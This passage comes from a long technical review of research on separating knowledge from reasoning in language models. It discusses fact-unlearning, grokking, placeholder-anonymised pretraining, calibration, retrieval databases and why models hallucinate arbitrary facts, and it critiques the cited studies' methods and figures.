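Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers. They suggest that developers need not cover every case in pretraining and could concentrate on texts that demonstrate procedures. This is encouraging for developers who want to leave out trivia, but the study covers only easy maths and a small sample of the training data. The researchers also removed nothing from pretraining, so we don't know how well the models would calculate slopes if trained without the factual documents.

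In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a trained model, aiming for those that serve only to recite memorised text. Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. A direction that matters for a single memorised passage has high curvature for that passage but low curvature when averaged over millions of tokens, because few other texts depend on it. Directions that many texts depend on keep a high average.

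The researchers estimated these averages for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and deleted the low-curvature components from three of its later layers. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a test set of passages from its training data word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
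|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one set of trivia questions, accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 65%, but accuracy with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt fell only from 76% to 72%. On logical expressions such as "False or not (True) and False", accuracy rose from 76% to 81%.

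This is the best evidence that some reasoning can survive a loss of knowledge. Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility of training smaller models that specialise in reasoning. But the edited model still answered most of the factual questions it could answer before, so it was far from a model with few facts. It also predicted ordinary text somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The researchers do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect some to resurface with further training.

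Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, make a much bolder claim. They propose that a model must forget facts in order to become a "pure neural logic core". Their argument uses gradients, the directions in weight space along which a loss rises fastest. Suppose the gradient for recalling facts, g_fact, is nearly at right angles to the gradient for reasoning, g_logic. A small training step of size η along the first then changes the reasoning loss by at most about

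η × δ × ‖g_fact‖ × ‖g_logic‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient and δ is the largest size that the cosine of the angle between them can have. If δ is close to zero, forgetting should cost the model almost no reasoning. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11, but between recalling a fact and reading it from a supplied text. They did not measure it for maths or logic.

In a tiny experiment, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to forget which countries 15 cities are in, while rewarding it for giving the right country when the prompt contained it. After this training, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the prompt did not contain the country, but it answered every question correctly when the prompt did. The accuracy of a simple classifier used to predict the country from one of the model's layers also fell to chance. At least by these tests, the model had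 forgotten the 15 facts.

The evidence for better reasoning is two sample answers to grade-school maths problems, without any score. The original model had solved both problems correctly, so the edited model had no errors to correct. The edited model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1", which the original did not, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this format could be a side effect of training. Forgetting 15 cities could also hardly free much capacity in a model of that size, so the experiment barely supports the theory.

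### The case against separation

Goedecke accepts that small models have become surprisingly good and that looking up a fact can be more efficient than storing it. His main objection is that a model may lose a reasoning technique if it loses the examples that teach it. He argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after using it many times, so the examples may be "load-bearing".

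The maths results of Merullo and colleagues fit this worry. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on counting objects and from 29% to 12% on arithmetic with several steps, while its score on university-level computer science questions did not change.

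Merullo and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the model memorised sums, much as it memorised capital cities, or calculates them with a precise mechanism that it needs for few other texts. The edit would remove such a mechanism as if it were a memory. In either case, reasoning also depends on the weights that appear to store trivia.

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence), Yang, Gao and Wu tried to measure how much knowledge and reasoning each contribute to accuracy in different subjects. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. They treated accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy after reasoning as the contribution of reasoning. That change is the share of answers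 that reasoning corrects minus the share that it changes from right to wrong. In the smallest Qwen model, reasoning corrected 13.8% of all answers but made 17.7% wrong, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points.

| Subject | Average change with written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 |
| Physics | +11.5 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 |
| Computer science | +4.4 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 |
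| Law | −0.9 |
| History | −1.4 |
| Political science | −3.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a treaty gains little from thinking about it longer, and may abandon a guess that happened to be correct. They also think that poor knowledge damages reasoning, because a model that knows less introduces more false statements as it writes. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reasoned, 53% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 7% for one with 70 billion. But the larger model differs in many other ways, and the study did not separately test whether knowledge explains the gap.

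The division between knowledge and reasoning is also rough, because an immediate answer to a physics question can involve some reasoning, which this method counts as knowledge. The pattern across subjects also varies between models. Reasoning lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score in law by 2.3 points, but raised the score of QwQ, a model of the same size from the same developer trained specifically to reason, by 10.5 points. Some of what looked like a lack of legal knowledge may therefore have been a lack of skill in using that knowledge.

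Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that knowledge grows more with model size than reasoning does, but they say the opposite in their conclusion. Their figures support the abstract. Between the smallest and largest ordinary Qwen models, accuracy on immediate answers rose by 25.6 points, while the contribution of reasoning rose by 5.4. This gives some support to the idea of a cognitive core, since it suggests that small models mainly lack facts.

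Goedecke's second objection concerns model size. He cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more abstract internal concepts, such as "animal" or "pet" where a small model had only "dog". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts, and a model needs many parameters to form them, removing trivia will not make a small model reason like a large one.

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) describes training models from scratch on networks of linked facts and testing them on facts left out of training. With enough training, smaller models did as well as larger ones. The model size needed grew roughly in proportion to the network's complexity, with each parameter handling at most about 0.008 bits of that complexity. In this narrow setting, then, a model can be smaller if it has a simpler set of facts to reason about. The experiment did not test whether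 a small model can form broad concepts.

### Learning a rule from facts and their consequences

It is hard to tell which facts an ordinary model read in training and which it inferred. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by using artificial facts. They trained models on single facts and some of their consequences, then tested them on other consequences. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

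In a small example family tree, Nora has two children, Mia and Leo, a brother, Omar, and a father, Karl. The training text also describes another family, but only in single facts.

| Sentences | Role |
|---|---|
| Mia's mother is Nora. Leo's mother is Nora. Nora's brother is Omar. Nora's father is Karl. | Single facts, in training |
| Leo's mother's brother is Omar. Leo's mother's father is Karl. Mia's mother's father is Karl. | Consequences, in training |
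| Mia's mother's brother is Omar. | Test with familiar facts |
| Tara's mother is Uma. Uma's brother is Viktor. | Single facts, in training but never part of a chain |
| Tara's mother's brother is Viktor. | Test with facts never used in a chain |

The ratio of inferred to stated facts is the number of consequences in training divided by the number of single facts that may appear in chains. For Mia's family it is 3/4, or 0.75. The real experiment had 2,000 artificial people or things with 20 facts each, so each fact could lead to up to 20 consequences and the ratio could be much higher.

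At a ratio of 7.2, the model learned nearly all its training sentences within about 14,000 steps. At that point it could complete at most 9% of the new consequences of familiar facts, such as Mia's uncle, so it had mostly memorised. After about 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this delayed change from memorising to generalising.

The change came sooner when the ratio was higher. At a ratio of 18, the model completed 97% of the new consequences before it had finished learning the training sentences. When Wang and colleagues added more people and facts but kept the ratio the same, the model generalised no sooner relative to memorisation.

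They explain this by counting what the model has to store. Memorising Mia's family takes seven entries, one for each of the four facts and three consequences. Using the rule takes six, because the model needs the four facts and a second copy of the two that can form the second step, Nora's brother and Nora's father. With nine consequences per fact, memorising takes ten entries per fact, while the rule takes at most two. Training usually includes weight decay, which pushes the weights to stay small and so favours the solution that needs fewer entries. Stronger weight decay made the models generalise sooner, as expected if this explanation is right.

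The model needs second copies because information passes through its layers in one direction. The lower layers work out that Mia's mother is Nora, and the upper layers then have to look up Nora's brother, so they need their own record of him. Training doesn't lead the upper layers to store Uma's brother, because he never appears in a chain. The model should therefore fail to name Tara's uncle, even though it has stored both that Uma is Tara's mother and who Uma's brother is. On questions of this kind, the models scored zero at every ratio, and at the ratio of 7.2, even 2 million training steps made no difference. When the lower and upper halves of the network shared their weights, the model learned to answer such questions, but slowly.

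The models could, however, compare even facts that had never appeared in a comparison. To decide whether Tara is older than Mia, a model can look up both ages at once in the same layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of either fact.

A further experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to withholding facts so that a model must infer them. They removed a tenth of the values, such as Tara's age, from the training text. For each missing value, the text still contained about 54 comparisons with people whose ages were given, for instance that Tara is older than Mia and younger than Karl. When asked to compare two people whose ages were both missing, the model was right 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. It could also state most of the missing values directly, although it was never trained to state those values.

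GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with thousands of the same facts in the prompt, reached at most 37%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A small network inferred facts that its training data only implied, which is the more lasting result. However, the data contained many clues to each of those facts, and the experiment covered only comparisons. In the experiments with chains, the training text stated each individual fact.

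### Tests on real text

Ordinary text rarely spells out so many consequences. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) counted about one consequence for every two single facts in 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They used a language model to generate more facts and more consequences, which raised the ratio to 8 consequences per fact for comparisons and 6.25 for chains. They then trained a small model from scratch on each set.

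The model again succeeded at comparisons. On questions such as whether two landmarks are in the same country, its accuracy with facts not used in any training question rose from 59% to 96%. The lower figure is not far above guessing, since these are yes-or-no questions. The model again failed at chains when the facts had never been part of one, scoring only 7%, compared with 93% on new combinations of familiar facts. When the training data was full Wikipedia-style paragraphs instead of short statements, the gains were modest even for comparisons.

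Some of the generated facts were false, but Abramov and colleagues found that these could still help because the model needed practice in connecting facts. This fits the work of Morishita and colleagues, who taught logic with invented facts. But Abramov and colleagues acknowledge that false facts may also displace true ones in the model's memory, which is a particular risk in medicine and law.

Wang and colleagues concluded only that a higher ratio makes generalisation faster. Later papers often treat the ratio as a threshold, which Abramov and colleagues put at about 3.6 and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts at about 5.4. Both numbers are among the ratios that Wang and colleagues happened to try, so it is safer to treat the effect as gradual than to assume a fixed cut-off.

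*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) raised the ratio of chained sentences to facts from two to four. Standard models got better at new combinations of facts that had appeared in chains, but no better at using facts that had never appeared in one.

Writing out the steps may help more. In Huang and colleagues' artificial world, where a mixture of facts and chains did help with facts of this kind, the model named each person along the chain before moving on to the next. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, because a name the model has written down goes back in at the bottom layer, where all the single facts are available. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test showed that without written steps, even having the facts in the prompt is often not enough.

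### Which facts seem dispensable

Names, dates and other details that few texts use seem easiest to do without. When Merullo and colleagues edited their model, its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, but its accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points. Rare facts seem to occupy weights that little else depends on, so deleting them does limited damage to logic and reading. Common facts appear more closely tied to the rest of the model, so removing them might do more damage.

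Developers can also leave out a value that follows from other facts, as the missing ages show, if the training text contains enough clues and the question suits the way the network looks things up. The model has to get a detail that nothing else implies from the prompt or a database.

Removing procedures would harm reasoning much more than removing facts. The documents that helped most with slopes showed how to calculate one, and abstract training data improves reasoning by giving practice in procedures. In arithmetic, it can be difficult to separate facts from procedures. A statement such as 80 + 160 = 240 looks like a fact to memorise, but a model that gets it wrong also gets the sheep problem wrong.

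There is less evidence that reasoning depends on concepts. Goedecke's argument and the small gains from reasoning in law and history make it plausible that a model needs them. But a law exam question can require both the concept of a contract and the name of a case, and Yang and colleagues did not separate the two. None of these studies removed a concept, such as what a brother is, and then measured how well the model could still reason.

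## Does a model trained without names and facts judge its own certainty better?

The experiments on abstract data and deleted weights measured only what models could still do. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues measured whether confidence matched accuracy in "knowledgeless" models, which they trained on text with placeholders instead of names. These models were better calibrated than ordinary ones when the prompt included a relevant text. But the study did not measure calibration on questions without such a text, and the placeholders themselves may explain much of the improvement.

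### From names to placeholders

The program that inserts the placeholders looks for the names of people, places, organisations, products, events and books, among others. Each placeholder gives the type of name and a number:

- Before: Napoleon was born in Ajaccio on 15 August 1769. Ajaccio is on Corsica.
- After: PERSON74 was born in GPE12 on 15 August 1769. GPE12 is on LOCATION31.

GPE is short for "geopolitical entity", meaning a country, state or city. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so a model can still infer that PERSON74 was born on LOCATION31. Napoleon gets a new number in the next document, so the model can't link facts about him across documents. Cohen and colleagues kept dates and quantities because they thought a model might need them to understand the text.

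Some facts get through. In a manual check of 50 documents, the program had missed 10–13% of the names. A description can also identify someone without a name, such as "the emperor who lost his last battle in 1815 and died in exile on a remote island". Pronouns still reveal whether a person is a man or a woman.

Cohen and colleagues trained the models in pairs that shared the same design, settings and amount of training text. One model in each pair learned from the original text and the other from the anonymised version. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and most trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. One pair with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of more varied text, and another on 20 billion.

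The researchers then fine-tuned every model on practice questions from each benchmark. For the anonymised models, they also replaced the names in both the practice and test questions. For example, software replaced the names in "Where was Napoleon born?" and the accompanying text with placeholders, the model answered "GPE12", and the software changed this back to "Ajaccio".

### Recall and reading

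The anonymised models could recall very little but were better readers. These are the scores, in per cent, for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens:

| Test | Standard model | Anonymised model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements (LAMA), closed-book | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| Questions about Wikipedia (SQuAD), closed-book | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA with a text | 43.2 | 48.5 |
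| SQuAD with a text | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) with a text | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| Spotting unsupported answers (HaluBench) | 64.3 | 74.7 |

Most of the facts do seem to be missing from the weights, since Cohen and colleagues give the same closed-book average, 2.9%, for a test with real names. Low scores on questions containing only placeholders would be weak evidence of this, because nobody can tell where PERSON74 was born.

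### Calibration with a text supplied

Cohen and colleagues measured calibration on questions that came with a text. At every amount of training, the anonymised models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) and a higher AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training tokens | ECE, standard | ECE, anonymised | AUROC, standard | AUROC, anonymised |
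|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.742 | 0.781 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.806 |

The anonymised models also abstained more often. In a test where a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question, the anonymised model trained on 10 billion tokens declined to answer 19% of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the standard model. It still scored higher, at 44.9% against 35.7%, so it was not simply declining at random.

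In one example, the anonymised model behaved as the researchers had hoped. The models had to check the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, using evidence that neither supported nor contradicted it. The standard model called the claim false, while the anonymised model answered that there was not enough information. However, Cohen and colleagues do not report each model's abstention rates separately for passages with and without the answer, so it is hard to tell how often the extra abstentions were justified.

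The researchers also gave each model a confidence threshold below which it would not answer. On LAMA, averaged over five pairs of models, 59.0% of the anonymised models' attempted answers were then correct, compared with 41.6% for the standard models. The anonymised models also answered slightly more of the total questions correctly, 28.0% compared with 24.9%.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained the models to abstain. They fine-tuned each model on part of the practice questions and tested it on the rest. For each question it got wrong, they changed the target answer to "I don't know the answer" and trained the model again. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose to 73.6% for the anonymised models and 52.7% for the standard ones, but both kinds of model answered fewer questions correctly overall.

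The paper reports two different sets of averages for F1, a combined score that rewards both correct answers and coverage. The text gives 29.0 for the anonymised models and 23.2 for the standard ones, while the table gives 34.1 and 28.0. The table's averages match its individual rows. They are lower than the F1 scores with a simple threshold, 37.5 and 30.9, so training to abstain raised precision but considerably reduced coverage.

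### Better judgement or better reading?

A model can become better calibrated by reading better, even if its confidence stays the same. Suppose a standard model is 47% confident on average and gets 36% of its answers right. If an anonymised model is equally confident but gets 45% right, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 11 points to 2.

The anonymised models were more accurate at reading, and Cohen and colleagues do not report average confidence, so the ECE figures can't show whether the models had become better at judging their own answers. AUROC is more informative because it depends only on whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. It rose from 0.768 to 0.806, which suggests that the models' judgement improved modestly.

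The way the researchers measured confidence may also favour the anonymised models. They used the probability of the first token in the answer. A placeholder is a single token, so this is the model's confidence in the whole name. But an ordinary name often consists of several tokens. If a standard model gives "Aj" a probability of 0.80, and then gives "accio" 0.75, its confidence in "Ajaccio" is

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

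If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the first-token method gives it an error of 0.20. That error could make standard models look more overconfident than they are. The method could also lower their AUROC, because names vary in their number of tokens.

Another possible explanation is how far training had progressed. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) found that image classifiers and the language models Llama and Qwen were better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and grew overconfident later. A standard model already has facts about the people in the practice questions, so it may fit those questions sooner and so become overconfident sooner.

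Cohen and colleagues reject undertraining as an explanation because the anonymised models had a higher pretraining loss yet did better on the tests. But placeholders are harder to predict than names, so the losses are not comparable. Even if they were, a higher loss would not rule out undertraining. Measuring calibration at several points during fine-tuning would test this more directly.

### Do placeholders make the task easier?

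Researchers have long used placeholders in reading tests. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced a set of questions about CNN and Daily Mail news stories with numbered placeholders instead of names, so that a model had to find the answer in the story rather than rely on background knowledge. The numbering changed each time a story came up.

Placeholders can also make questions easier. In *CliCR* (2018), a set of questions about medical case reports, a neural network did much better when placeholders replaced the medical terms. One possible reason is that it then had only a few hundred candidate answers to learn, instead of several orders of magnitude more.

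Cohen and colleagues' placeholders also reveal the type of each name. If a passage mentions three people and one town, the answer to "Where was PERSON74 born?" is almost certainly the placeholder that starts with GPE. A standard model has to recognise that Ajaccio is a town, but the program that inserted the placeholders has already done this for the anonymised model.

Placeholders can have the opposite effect on a model that has not trained on them. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested ordinary models, gives the example of a question about solar eclipses that became impossible to answer reliably once placeholders replaced "Earth" and "Sun". The effect varied between questions, and so between datasets. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that reading models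 also made more mistakes when ordinary substitute names replaced those in a passage, across five datasets and three model designs.

A fair control would therefore be a standard model that keeps its facts but learns to use placeholders during fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues did not include one. They did compare several other ways of altering the training text, using 10 billion tokens each time:

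| Change to the training text | Score on Natural Questions with retrieved passages | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 0.115 |
| Random tokens hidden | 36.9 | 0.109 |
| Longer stretches hidden | 37.5 | 0.107 |
| Names swapped for random names of the same type | 38.1 | 0.104 |
| Names replaced with placeholders | 44.9 | 0.083 |

The swapped names are the most useful comparison. If Mozart's name replaces Napoleon's, the model cannot learn where Napoleon was born, yet swapping produced only about a third of the improvement in ECE that placeholders did. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the placeholders matters, because they hide who someone is but keep the relationships in the text. That is reasonable, but it weakens the idea that having fewer facts is enough to make a model better calibrated. Swapping may also have made the text incoherent, if Napoleon became Mozart in one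 sentence and Cleopatra in the next. The researchers do not say whether they kept the swaps consistent, and they give no closed-book score for the model trained on swapped names.

Two further experiments separate the loss of facts from practice with placeholders, although they measured only accuracy:

| Model | Reading facts from a text | Closed-book recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.1% | 34.1% |
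| Half the names replaced | 44.5% | 20.9% |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3% | 9.0% |
| All detected names replaced | 48.1% | 2.9% |
| Standard training first, then anonymised text | 46.8% | 28.5% |

The model trained on ordinary text and then on anonymised text kept most of its facts and still gained about three quarters of the improvement in reading. It also read better than the model trained with half the names replaced, which remembered less. A model can apparently learn to rely on a supplied text without first losing its own knowledge. If the same is true of calibration, improving it may not require withholding facts.

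Some of the advantage remained when the test used real names. The anonymised model's score on FEVER fell from 93.8% to 89.6%, which is still higher than any standard model's score in the main results. However, the paper's tables are not always consistent, so comparisons within a table are safer than comparisons between tables. For the standard model with 1.7 billion parameters, the four reading scores average 50.6% in the main results but 43.1% in the experiments above.

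### Questions without a text

The calibration results have little bearing on cases where a user just asks where Napoleon was born. If software replaces his name with PERSON74, the model can't work out the answer from the question. An anonymised model could be well calibrated here by giving every possible place a very low probability.

The model's training encourages it to be confident only when the text contains the answer. Suppose there are 100 possible placeholders for places, numbered at random. If the text has not yet mentioned a birthplace, the best prediction after "PERSON74 was born in" gives each placeholder a 1% chance. If the text has already given the birthplace as GPE12, the best prediction is close to certain. The model practices this over billions of tokens, which could explain much of its better calibration, though Cohen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

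But the model's low confidence about PERSON74 is not a judgement about Napoleon, because the placeholder hides his name. The model would be just as uncertain about the capital of France for the same reason. If the software left Napoleon's name in place, the model would read a word it had rarely seen in training. It might then be appropriately uncertain or guess confidently, as the small networks trained by Zucchet and colleagues did with unfamiliar people. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model may do better when no useful text is available.

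### Moving facts to a database

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) leave names in the training text but discourage the model from memorising the facts attached to them. Zhao and colleagues called the same design a "large memory language model" in the 2025 version of the paper. The new name, "limited memory language model", reflects the aim of limiting what the weights store.

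They first had to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked a sample of documents, and the researchers discarded its least predictable annotations. They used the rest to train a smaller model, which marked the whole collection. The result was a database of 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, and a training text with a look-up before each fact:

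Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model trains on this text with a small change to the usual loss:

L(θ) = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where mₜ is 0 for the value inside the brackets and for the marker that closes them, and 1 for everything else. The model learns to write the request, "Napoleon, birth date", and to predict the second date, which it can copy from the first. In use, the model writes the request and pauses while software inserts the closest match from the database.

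Looking up facts more than doubled accuracy. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. Their 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for a standard model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. On questions about obscure people and things, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 50.8%. About two thirds of the claims in their model's biographies still lacked support.

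The weights still held some facts. With the database switched off, the model correctly completed 38.5% of factual statements on a test called T-REx, about three quarters of the standard model's 52.0%. The weights may have retained facts partly because the look-ups covered only facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and value.

A developer can remove a fact from the database by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with invented authors, each described in 20 questions and answers. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the affected authors from those of a model that had never learned about them. The model's other knowledge was unaffected, whereas a competing method that changed the weights made the model less useful. This is strong evidence that deletion works for facts stored only in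 the database. Deletion cannot remove a fact that is also stored in the weights, as some evidently were in the T-REx test.

### Newer designs with separate memories

A request such as "Napoleon, birth date" works only if the database uses a similar label and the fact fits into three parts. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with the model's internal state at the moment it needs a fact. That state is a list of numbers, and the software finds the stored fact whose numbers match it best. The facts can be any short piece of text, so a person can still read, change or delete them.

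With its database, a model with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual knowledge, while a standard model of the same size scored 1.3%. The 21.7% score was about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, the small model could look facts up in its database, while those much larger models relied on recall from their weights, which is what the test normally measures.

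With its database switched off, the new model scored 0.5% on SimpleQA. On T-REx, it scored 33.3%, compared with 50.5% for the standard model. Surprisingly, 16.2% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 11.9% in the standard model's. Feldman and colleagues do not explain this. The model may have learned to write more general statements when it has no fact to insert. That would be relevant to calibration, but nobody has tested whether it happens.

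Other designs store facts in a separate part of the network instead of a readable database:

- *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a large bank of extra parameters, of which the model uses only a small part for each text. Rarely used parts get fewer and more similar updates, which helps them retain uncommon facts.
- In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), switching off the separate memory left 29–44% of the original performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension.
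- *EngramEdit* (2026) applies 2,000 changes of fact to such a memory. The model's recall of the changed facts depended mainly on a small set of updated entries.
- *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) combines shared neurons with separate groups for individual sources.

These results support the idea that a network can store much of its factual knowledge separately from its reading ability. But the complete models still have their facts, so the results don't show how a model behaves without them. *KARLA* (2026) trains a model to answer from a collection of facts that the user already has, which is closer to ordinary use of a database.

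### Deciding when to look something up

Karpathy predicted that a model with few facts would recognise what it did not know and look it up. Cohen and colleagues tested something close to this by letting their models choose whether to search Wikipedia, answer directly or abstain. On Natural Questions, the results for the 10-billion-token pair were:

| Measure | Standard model | Anonymised model |
|---|---|---|
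| Questions on which it searched | 41% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Answers without support | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The anonymised model searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers, as Karpathy would expect. But it did not search on 44% of the questions, though it could recall almost nothing and so should have searched nearly every time. Cohen and colleagues do not say how many of those questions it declined to answer, so we can't tell how often it failed to recognise that a fact was missing.

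Feldman and colleagues found a similar weakness. Forcing their model to look something up before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had not always looked up a fact when it needed one. When it did look something up, the software often returned the wrong entry, which caused most of its errors on questions about obscure subjects. Low confidence in its own memory would not have prevented those errors.

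A database can show that a fact is missing, however confident the model is. Zhao and colleagues point out that software can detect when a look-up finds no match. In their biography test, the database then returned the word "unknown" and the model kept writing instead of abstaining, although it had never trained on such cases. In the experiments by Feldman and colleagues, the model also did not abstain after a failed look-up, but answered from its weights.

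In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) had models practise searching throughout pretraining. A smaller model inserted search queries into ordinary web text, and software added the results. As in the work by Zhao and colleagues, the results did not count towards the loss. The new models, which had between 360 million and 3.3 billion parameters, recalled fewer facts than standard models trained with the same computing power, but answered more questions correctly when they could search. One with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat a standard model with 3.3 billion on questions that required factual knowledge.

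Part of the search-trained models' advantage may shrink as models get larger. When a stronger model wrote the search queries, the search-trained models did better than the standard ones at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but worse at 3.3 billion. Every answer in the tests also began with a search, so the tests measured how well the models used search results, but not whether the models recognised when they needed them.

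Models that rely heavily on supplied text will also follow it when it is wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues altered facts in the evidence, for instance by changing Albert Einstein's year of birth from 1879 to 1889. These changes shifted the search-trained models towards the false answer more than they did the standard models. Cohen and colleagues' anonymised model handled misleading text better, scoring 82.6% against 78.5%, but their test added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence and left the fact in question unchanged. A model that has never learned when Einstein was born has little basis for detecting the error in a document that gives the year as 1889. Its confidence may correctly reflect what the document supports and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

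## Does training a model to infer make it guess when it does not know?

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a small network inferred ages that were missing from its training text, because the text contained dozens of clues to each one. A model trained to make such inferences may also guess when it has no clues.

Training for reasoning often makes models less willing to say "I don't know", and the main reason seems to be that it usually rewards only right answers. When researchers also reward abstention, models decline to answer far more often, though they usually give fewer right answers. These experiments used models with ordinary pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained without certain facts.

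### Facts that nobody can infer

Models can't fill some gaps in their knowledge by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The paper calls a birthday an arbitrary fact, meaning that the right answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions, so a model can't infer it from other people's birthdays.

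Their proof starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a statement is true. Take a large set of birthday statements, half of them true and half false. Any language model can act as a judge if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ,

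where |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. A model that has never seen a person's birthday misjudges about half of the statements about it, so almost every date it writes for that person will be wrong.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many people's birthdays appear only once in a text, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. With N training examples, of which a share s are facts seen once, the error rate is very likely to be at least

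s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are each the only mention of a person's birthday. Then s is 0.20 and the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. With only a million statements and the same s, the bound falls to about 8%, so it is most informative for large amounts of data. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats each one many times.

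Good calibration does not prevent these errors. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated about a birthday that was not in its training data, but if it has to give a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid the error, it must say "I don't know" when its confidence is low, and pretraining alone does not reliably teach this. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for well-calibrated models fresh from pretraining, and not for finished models, which can decline to answer.

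The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text. Deliberate withholding breaks this assumption, because users will still ask about whatever the developer removed. The formula therefore gives no error rate for such a model. But if the missing fact is arbitrary, the model can still only look it up, decline to answer or guess.

### Why guessing scores better

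Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test asks for 3,650 birthdays that a model has never seen, and gives one point for each right answer with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that guesses every time can expect to score 10 points and give about 3,640 false dates. It would still rank above a model that declines every question, which scores zero.

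A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

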